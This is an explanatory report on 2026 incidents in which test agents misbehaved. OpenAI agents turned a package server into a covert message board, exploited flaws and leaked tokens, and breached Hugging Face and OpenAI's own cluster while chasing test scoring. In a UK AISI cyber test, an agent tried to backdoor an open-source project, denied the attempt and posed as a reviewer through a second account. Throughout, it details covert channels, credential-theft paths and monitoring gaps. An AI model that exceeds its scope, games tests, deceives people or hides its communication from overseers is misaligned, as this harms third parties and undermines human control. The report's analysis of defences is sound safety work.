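Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment used an ordinary package server to contact each other and reach the internet. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and others took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. No outsider was involved, unlike in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where an attacker controlled the service that misled the agents. The OpenAI agents were misaligned, since nobody had directed them to do any of this. Most of what is publicly known comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

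### The intended design

OpenAI trains and tests its models partly by giving them tasks on a computer. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python and other tools. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the rules varied by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could open web pages through WebCache, a centrally controlled service. Most agents were supposed to work alone, but OpenAI gave some a tool for collaborating.

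Many tasks need extra software packages, which usually come from public repositories such as npm or PyPI. To avoid connecting the containers to the internet, OpenAI ran JFrog's Artifactory as a package proxy. The containers could contact Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to download packages. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still called this "a highly isolated environment".

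Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Sharing a credential saves the work of creating and distributing thousands of logins but makes it harder to tell which agent did what. OpenAI's network controls were partly meant to make each model's network activity traceable.

Artifactory is a hub on a reach graph. OpenAI intended its connections to carry only packages and requests for packages. If agents can send anything else through them, 1,200 links to one server connect 719,400 pairs of agents.

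### Notes between agents in May

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The attempt failed and left a file on the server. The first such file in OpenAI's list of events is from 20 April, so agents had been able to write there for at least two and a half weeks.

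On 12 May an agent in another run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

The agents built this board with the shared credential and, in OpenAI's words, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The credential was for installing packages, but any holder could also write files that the others could read. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, no agent had permission to contact another, but every agent with the credential had the authority to do so through the server.

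### Internet access and administrator rights

By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to help find a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses. OpenAI's network rules blocked such requests from containers but allowed them from Artifactory.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused WebCache, the permitted route to the web. They found six Hugging Face tokens that people had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. They also set up a small program on the site that passed their requests on to other websites. OpenAI mentions no software flaw in this episode, so web access and a leaked token may have been enough. It found no evidence linking the episode to the later attack.

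According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June that it described as highly persistent. This model also had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages left by earlier agents. Agents running it later did most of the hacking.

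On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The shared login, "reader", gave them ordinary access, and they used a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to get an administrator's token. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" one agent wrote in its reasoning, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Within 22 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts.

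By 29 June they were running their own commands on the server. Their activity overloaded it, and it went down late on 4 July.

### A rebuilt server and a new message board

On 5 July OpenAI's security staff found one of the agents' accounts and signs that someone had taken over the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they started a rebuilt server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known way to gain administrator rights. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

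The repair kept agents off the internet for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent opened a public bug-tracking page. On 9 July another agent, which had taken over the virtual machine its container ran on, tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it used another previously unknown flaw to go through Artifactory instead. JFrog confirms that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and has released a fix to its customers.

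The message board also returned on 8 July. Agents could create folders on the server and see the names of other agents' folders, so they wrote their messages as folder names. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the server accepted these requests without a login, so removing the shared credential didn't prevent them.

Some agents had already found another way to exchange messages that week, through the names of pages they asked Artifactory to fetch, which the server stored where others could see them. A download-only login might still have allowed this, because a shared cache can reveal what its users have requested.

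Rebuilding the server also didn't change what the models had learned, even if deleting the old messages removed the techniques written in them. OpenAI had trained the persistent model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. It found that agents had sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to them that they could use Artifactory as a message board.

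### About 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

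About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the persistent research model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the tests.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files. More agents joined as OpenAI launched further runs on 10 and 11 July.

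The agent that started the main board later sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Discoveries and stolen credentials could therefore remain available after the agent that found them had stopped. A container's potential reach came to include whatever other agents had obtained and shared.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Nothing indicates that anyone stopped them because of the attack, so luck may have limited what the agents did next.

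METR's figures cover only 26 June to 13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigation, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This leaves out the May message board and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. US Rep. Casar criticized these gaps in a letter that his office published.

METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during that period. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't read that much text themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes noticed only much later. They also couldn't question the persistent model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The broad counts are probably more reliable than the accounts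 of what individual agents intended.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's explanation starts with tasks that the agents couldn't solve but rarely gave up on. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also concluded that some tasks might be impossible, and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

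OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. Agents were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board the longer they could work. Hard tasks and long runs probably reinforced each other, because an agent that solves its task quickly has little time or reason to look for a message board.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. In August, OpenAI added that the agents had misunderstood the scoring and that the attack did not improve their scores. On either account, the narrow goal did little to limit the damage, since the agents took over servers and collected credentials to pass a test.

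Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour on a smaller scale. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the persistent model.

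The agents also influenced each other. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. This worked much like a prompt injection, except that the text came from another of OpenAI's own agents. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and another declined because it wasn't part of its task. But according to METR, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

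### Inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July

Some agents kept attacking Artifactory while others were inside Hugging Face. From 9 July, one of them used an unknown flaw to put its own container image (a ready-made copy of a program and everything it needs) in place of a trusted one in the server's cache. The aim was to control the program it was supposed to attack in its test. As with a poisoned npm package, the potential reach depended on who would install the replacement next. Other runs that requested the trusted image might have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

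On 13 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to run commands on Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens, which let them create their own tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and also made themselves administrators. They could do this without a new flaw because the earlier agents had left everything they needed on the shared server. The later agents ran on a different internal model, one from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra.

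Also on 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to get from Artifactory's container to the machine running it. This machine was part of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run containers. In the talk Willison quotes, OpenAI said that some of the cluster's service accounts, which programs use to identify themselves, had too many permissions. The agents exploited these permissions as they moved through the cluster, and eventually gained administrator rights over all of it.

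They also obtained tokens for three central services: OpenAI's store of secrets, its identity and access system, and the research environment's CI platform. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors used by OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created new entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

That monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. By 14:43, the agents were reading the secrets. One of them solved its assigned task at 17:34. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

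On 20 July the staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and cut the research containers off from Artifactory. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, but METR's investigation didn't cover this part.

The potential reach is harder to judge, since an identity system and a CI platform can give access to many other systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* says very little is known about this last attack, but suggests it may have happened because a model of the Astra family came across the message board for the first time.

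### What the shared credential allowed and what needed a flaw

The agents needed flaws in software for some steps but not for others:

| Date | What the agents gained | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A way to exchange messages | The shared credential |
| 26 May | Internet access through Artifactory | A flaw in Artifactory |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over Artifactory | The shared credential and an unknown flaw |
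| 8 July | A new message board | Requests that needed no login |
| 8–9 July | Internet access again | A separate unknown flaw |
| 13 July | Administrator rights again | A further unknown flaw |
| 19 July | Administrator rights once more | A signing key left by earlier agents |
| 19 July | Control of the underlying machine | A publicly known flaw in Linux |
| 19 July | Administrator rights over the cluster | Among other things, overly broad service accounts |

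A careful audit of permissions could have found the first message board, which relied only on access OpenAI had granted. It couldn't have found the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but it could have shown how much depended on that one program having none. Any flaw that made Artifactory fetch arbitrary addresses would give every container that used it a connection to the internet.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this "just bad design". He writes that the agents were isolated from each other but could all reach one shared component with network access. Security engineers have long assumed that someone will eventually break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code), so they add further barriers. OpenAI replies in part that it had tested its sandbox and that the agents combined several unknown flaws to get out.

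Horatau seems right to criticize the design, since OpenAI was running a hacking test and could expect its agents to look for flaws. But the agents' skill also mattered, because they found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product within weeks. A company that had planned for weaker models might reasonably have expected that to take longer.

Giving each agent its own credential would probably not have prevented the attack of 26 June, because the flaw turned ordinary access into administrator access. Separate credentials would mainly have made it easier to identify the responsible agents and cut them off. To keep the agents apart, OpenAI would also have had to stop them from seeing each other's files, folders and requests on the server.

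### Why the early alerts did not stop the runs

In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

The next warning came on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open connections. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the run's agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports.

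OpenAI doesn't give a reason for this advice. Staff may have found the explanation reassuring because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack, so signs of hacking could suggest that the test was working. The same scan from an accounting program would probably have caused more alarm. By then the agents had been administrators of Artifactory for less than a day, and stopping the run could have prevented the following week of activity.

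On 5 July the staff found much clearer evidence, including an account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They treated it as a break-in through a specific flaw, fixed the flaw and let the tests resume. They don't seem to have asked whether the same agents would look for another. Colleagues had described the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge had not heard about it.

Accounts of the cleanup also differ. Axios, reporting on the Black Hat talk, wrote that OpenAI cleared the message board, but OpenAI later said the clearing was a side effect of rebuilding the server. OpenAI's account fits better with the leaders not knowing about the board.

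The next alert that OpenAI reports came on 19 July, six days after the agents stole the signing key. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't run them on these tests. The company says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

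OpenAI's estimate is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, people received an alert and correctly identified the cause, but let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

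## Hugging Face in July 2026: from one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's servers open many of the datasets that users upload so that visitors can preview them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems through this preview service. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not yet know whose agents they were. On 27 July it published a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's technical report from August covers the same days, and the two companies agree on most of the path the agents took.

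### Exposed tokens and a service open to everyone

The agents had reached the internet through OpenAI's package server, and some of them tried to access private datasets on Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored. METR describes how they first used ordinary channels on 10 July, trying to open accounts and asking the owners of restricted datasets for access. A few owners agreed and others didn't answer. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

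That morning an agent found access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while METR mentions two that worked. The agent checked that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on the agents' message board. The tokens were already public, like those in Demir and colleagues' study, so finding them required no break-in.

The tokens gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, but an ordinary user can upload a dataset. A program called a *worker* then reads the dataset's settings and files to produce the preview. The workers ran inside Hugging Face's production network and held credentials for it. If a dataset can exploit the worker that opens it, a reach graph needs an arrow from every user account to a production system. Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the company's attack surface "enormous" because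 so many of its services run untrusted models and code.

At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its local files, including settings that contained production credentials. Hugging Face had a filter that limited which outside addresses a dataset could refer to, but it didn't cover files on the worker itself. The filter had blocked an earlier attempt, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. At around 16:00, another agent used a second flaw in the same service to run its own code on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

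### The other companies' systems that agents used

Agents ran much of the attack from an application they had taken over, rather than directly from OpenAI. They took it over on the morning of 9 July, after a customer of the cloud company Modal had put it online. The application belonged to CyberGym, another hacking test, and ran code that people submitted without requiring them to log in. The agents gained administrator rights inside the application's container and used it as a base for the rest of the attack.

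According to Willison, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not broken through Modal's own isolation. The application was useful because OpenAI's network rules didn't apply there, though it had no special connection to Hugging Face. An agent that could get one request out through the package server could use the application to contact almost any other site.

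The second stepping stone was a user's account at a company that stores software packages and container images. OpenAI calls the company only Organization 1. The user's token was also publicly exposed, and the agents had it by 9 July. They kept stolen credentials, attack tools and replies from Hugging Face's systems in the account until 13 July. They also used the account in their attacks on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected anything else at Organization 1.

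Agents also passed commands and results through public websites for sharing text, testing web requests and taking screenshots. They used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one of these sites, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The sites have good reputations, so a company that blocks only known malicious addresses would have let the traffic through.

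As far as OpenAI could establish, the agents reached only one customer's container and one user's account at these third parties. Neither owner was involved in OpenAI's tests. One had left an application open and the other had exposed a token, and the agents used both against somebody else.

### From a worker to the cluster

Each worker ran in a container on a *node*, one of the machines that make up a Kubernetes cluster. The agents moved on mostly by finding a credential and using it to reach the next one. These were the main ones:

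| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tokens | A public dataset | The users' accounts, including the right to upload datasets |
| A worker's production credential | The worker's settings | Data in protected datasets |
| A node's credential | A cloud service that the worker could contact | Information about that node and its containers |
| The access-management credential | A secret stored in the cluster | Administrator rights on more than one cluster |
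| A VPN key | The same secret | The internal network, including the route to the code repositories |
| A signing key | Secrets stored in the cluster | New tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine |
| A repository key | Hugging Face's production systems | Private code and the CI pipeline that builds it |

The cloud provider runs a service that gives each node its credentials. Hugging Face hadn't blocked containers from contacting this service, so code in a worker could obtain the node's credentials. Agents could then use them to request tokens for other programs on the node.

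Two settings made this much worse, according to Hatagale. A storage program's role allowed it to start containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped anyone from starting a container with full access to its host machine. The agents started one and gained root access (complete control) on a node. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they spread to eleven nodes, while OpenAI confirms root access on at least one.

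The agents then read a single stored secret that contained 136 keys, including the VPN key and the access-management credential. This credential belonged to a *connector*, the component that links a cluster to the tool Hugging Face used to control who could enter its clusters. Hugging Face had given several clusters the same connector credential and, through a setup error, placed it in Kubernetes' most powerful group. Citing the timeline, noze reports that the agents used the credential to gain administrator rights on several clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. Hatagale says they gained these rights on two clusters within one second.

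The tool also showed the agents a list of about 54 cluster destinations. The list shows where the tool could connect, not how far the break-in went. OpenAI confirms administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and, in another, the creation of a container with full access to the machine it ran on. It doesn't report that agents entered the rest, or that they tried each one and failed. The agents' potential reach may therefore have been far larger than the two or so clusters with confirmed serious access.

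According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to having administrator and machine-level access across several clusters. METR's approximate time for the first code run on a worker, and the timeline's time of 22:43 for administrator rights, suggest that gaining those rights took less than seven hours. The pattern resembles an identity snowball. Dividing the systems into many clusters gave little protection once one credential worked across them, and the same was true of Grafana Labs' repositories.

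### From the VPN to the code repositories

Hugging Face also restricted access to its code repositories by network location, so a key alone wasn't enough for requests from outside. The agents therefore first joined the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved devices connect as if they were inside. They used the stolen VPN key to enrol the CyberGym application's container on Modal, and the network then treated a machine that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI owned as one of Hugging Face's own.

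The two summaries of the timeline differ on the extent of this access. According to noze, the agents reached 181 enrolled devices, while Hatagale writes that they enrolled 181 times over the whole campaign. The second reading seems more likely, since the agents worked from short-lived environments that would have had to enroll repeatedly. In that case, the number is weak evidence of how many of Hugging Face's machines they could contact.

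Agents downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July one of them used a repository key to change the code on a separate branch of a private repository and open a draft pull request. This started the repository's CI pipeline, which ran the agent's code and sent a signal to an outside address. As at TanStack, the code ran before anyone had accepted the change. Hatagale thinks the agents were trying to read the build machine's token, but they didn't succeed.

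OpenAI writes that an agent modified a private repository, but noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face checked the repositories after the draft's branch was gone. OpenAI's account is more specific on this point, and Hugging Face accepts that the agents had write access.

### What they took and how much they tried

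Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. About 44% took place on Saturday 11 July, at an average of more than five a minute. Fortune (2026) reports that most actions failed. According to Hatagale, only 56 of the 17,613 (0.3%) sent stolen data out.

This count of actions is probably incomplete. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that it recovered from the application on Modal and matched with its own records. It writes about "the agent" because it saw one base of operations, whereas METR counted about 700 agents taking part. Some worked through OpenAI's package server or used results that others had published, which would have left fewer traces in the logs Hugging Face had. The count also begins two days before the agents got into Hugging Face, so it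 covers the whole campaign, not just actions inside the company.

According to the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI adds that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. Agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging platform, and accessed both.

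The agents also read an internal database, but Hugging Face found that they never wrote to it, and the company's network records rule out a bulk download. They put some stolen private data, at least part of it encrypted, in public repositories on Hugging Face so that other agents could collect it.

The agents reached little customer data, considering that they had administrator access to Hugging Face's clusters. This is probably largely because they were looking for information about their own test. An intruder looking for any valuable private model would have had different priorities.

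### Where the permissions held

One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a node's credential and tried to use it to list resources across the cluster and read stored secrets. The cluster rejected both requests because the credential, though genuine, allowed the agent to read only that node and its containers. Another agent held the connector's stolen credential, which allowed far more because Hugging Face had put it in the administrators' group.

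The node's narrow permissions weren't enough to protect the cluster. Other agents got further by requesting tokens for programs that ran on a node. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the node had little permission of its own but considerable authority through those programs.

The cloud accounts held up better. Many of the agents' requests used a setting that asks the cloud provider only to simulate an action. Hatagale reports that the cloud permissions refused every real change the agents attempted. Hatagale describes the simulated requests as deliberate restraint, and they may have been, but simulating an action is also a convenient way to find out what a credential allows. The refusals are better evidence of safety than the agents' apparent caution because they didn't depend on the agents' goals.

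Hatagale also counts rules about which containers may start as one of the controls that worked. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's explanation that the agents gained root because such a rule was missing. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had since introduced stricter controls of this kind.

The network barrier around the clusters blocked incoming connections, so agents in the application on Modal couldn't connect directly to a worker they controlled. But the workers' job required them to read and write datasets on Hugging Face, and the agents used this ordinary outgoing traffic to control them. The agents left commands in a public dataset, and their program on the workers checked it every five seconds and uploaded the results.

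### What the agents could have changed but didn't

Someone closed the draft pull request and deleted its branch, so the change was never merged or released. OpenAI doesn't say who closed it or whether the repository's rules would have blocked a merge. The repository key allowed the agent to write code to the repository and open pull requests, so the agent may have been able to go further. The change would have needed at least a merge and a release to reach Hugging Face's users. But the build machine had already run the agent's code, even though the pull request was only a draft.

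Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its users' public models, datasets or *Spaces*, which are small applications hosted on the site. It also found that the container images and packages it publishes matched their expected fingerprints. This check is stronger evidence than a search of the logs alone, provided the agents couldn't also alter the expected fingerprints.

Neither finding shows that a barrier prevented tampering. The user tokens the agents collected on 10 July had write access, so the agents could presumably have altered those users' public files without entering Hugging Face's internal systems. They seem not to have tried, perhaps because changing a model would have given them no information about their test. A misaligned agent with another goal, or a criminal with the same tokens, might have used them differently.

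### Late alerts and a successful lockout

Hugging Face used an AI model to sort its security alerts, and on 16 July it credited this system with discovering the attack. But the timeline later showed that several monitoring tools had detected something and nobody had raised the priority of their warnings as they should have. The two summaries differ on what failed. According to noze, the warnings were never connected during the attack, while Hatagale writes that the software did connect them but didn't alert the staff on call.

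In either case, the tools detected signs of the attack before people acted on them. The delay did more harm because the agents did most of their work on a Saturday. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Even with that change, an alert at 22:43 on 11 July would have left staff little time, but one about the first worker that afternoon could have given them several hours before the agents became administrators.

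On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access, revoked credentials and contacted Modal, which locked the agents out of the CyberGym application. The last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first agent ran code on a worker. Early on 12 July, something had ended most of the agents' runs at OpenAI, so the lockout caught a much smaller group. It was still worthwhile, because an agent had started the CI run that same day.

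Revoking the credentials worked. METR quotes agents that found their tokens invalid and their connections refused. One considered creating a new token but no longer had access to the system it needed to do so, and another posted on the message board that its token no longer worked. The agents' reasoning is probably the clearest evidence of what stopped them, since it shows them running out of ways to continue.

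Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the agents had stolen before it could revoke them all. It had recovered the logs from the application on Modal, but the agents had encoded much of the data. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that a full decoding revealed. Stopping there could have left most of the stolen credentials working.

Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model internally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. Hugging Face then rebuilt the compromised nodes, fixed the flaws in the dataset service, replaced credentials, and stopped containers from contacting the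 cloud service that had given out the nodes' credentials.

None of this revealed who was responsible. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating the attack on its own infrastructure, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the account at Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

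By then a week had passed since the lockout. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials the agents had stolen from it, but it couldn't stop the tests at OpenAI, where agents had taken over a research cluster on 19 July.

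## Test agents with a live internet connection: the UK AI Security Institute incident

On 28 July 2026, nine days after agents took over OpenAI's research cluster, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI is a government body that measures what new AI models can do. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get online.

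### A hacking test with open internet access

The agents had to break into a *cyber range*, a simulated company network for testing hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, one existing and one new. Each agent worked alone in a virtual machine that AISI had isolated from its other systems.

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The agents could therefore use any website open to the public, including GitHub. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI also switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking. The public can't use the models without these classifiers.

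### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is 21% and one of 35 is 3%, but these percentages don't show how likely each model is to misbehave. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online. The number of actions is even less informative, because most of the 19 came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

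### The attempt on an open-source project

That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, written for the security company Socket, summarizes AISI's technical report. The agent searched the internet for terms from the range's fictional setting, and chance matches led it to two developers and a public repository that had nothing to do with AISI. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically install updates of the repository's software. It then tried to get malicious code into the next release.

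The plan depended on four steps:

1. The agent proposes a change containing the code.
2. A maintainer merges the change, which exposes anyone who works on the project.
3. The repository's release workflow builds the code into new installers.
4. Everyone who downloads an installer and runs it also runs the agent's code.

The agent completed only the first step. A GitHub user noticed malicious instructions in a related bug report, tested the code in an isolated container and publicly warned the maintainer. SC Media (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork and the user as a 24-year-old. The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier posts and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

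The agent had no rights in the repository, but it could have reached everyone who installed the next version if one person had accepted its change. Its actual reach through this project was tiny. It could briefly run commands in the container where the GitHub user tested the code, but it found no credentials there. It also sent five file transfers under false names, two with malicious contents, and AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them.

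AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident. It had never seen an agent deceive a real person this seriously without being told to, though it can't yet tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

### How much protection human review gives

Human review could stop the attack in AISI's test because the agent had no other way to get its change into the release. It had to persuade someone else to merge the change, since its second account could post praise but had no permission to merge. At TanStack, by contrast, the malicious code never went through review, and LiteLLM's attacker had stolen both of the tokens needed to approve a release.

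The maintainer was also lucky that a stranger took the trouble to run the code safely. Gooding warns that an agent can fake much of what maintainers rely on to judge a contribution, such as the contributor's history and other people's comments. It can also approach many projects at once. If maintainers catch 95% of malicious proposals, an agent that tries 100 projects still gets into five on average. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

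Review also doesn't protect automated systems that run code before anyone has accepted it. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent put malicious code into repositories that GitHub's update service, Dependabot, processes automatically. The code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's containers, far more than the agent in the myNetwork case reached by trying to persuade people. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems, so isolation seems to have worked even though nobody had reviewed the code.

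### A token that other agents found

The agent behind the Dependabot case also left a GitHub token in a public file. According to Gooding, agents in separate runs found the token and took control of the account it belonged to. Agents left each other instructions in a shared repository. GitHub later suspended the account, and a Mythos 5 agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

AISI's agents exchanged messages on a public website that anyone can write to, whereas the agents at OpenAI had used an internal package server. Isolating AISI's test machines from each other therefore did little to stop the agents from communicating.

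### Why this was not a sandbox escape

The test design gave AISI's agents an internet connection, so they could reach GitHub without breaking out of the sandbox. AISI found no attempt to break out or to attack its own systems. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped. AISI would have had to remove the connection or limit it to the sites the agents needed for their tools.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access was unrestricted and the filters were off. AISI partly accepts the criticism. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

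The instructions had flaws too. AISI hadn't told the agents which uses of the internet it prohibited. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt also mistakenly ruled out the machine the agent was supposed to attack first, so the agent believed no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, as OpenAI's unsolved tasks seem to have done. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

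### Three days to notice and one hour to contain

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages.

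The quick response depended on an alert that came late and partly by chance, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI had nothing that could block an agent's actions during the test. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and tests to confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route.

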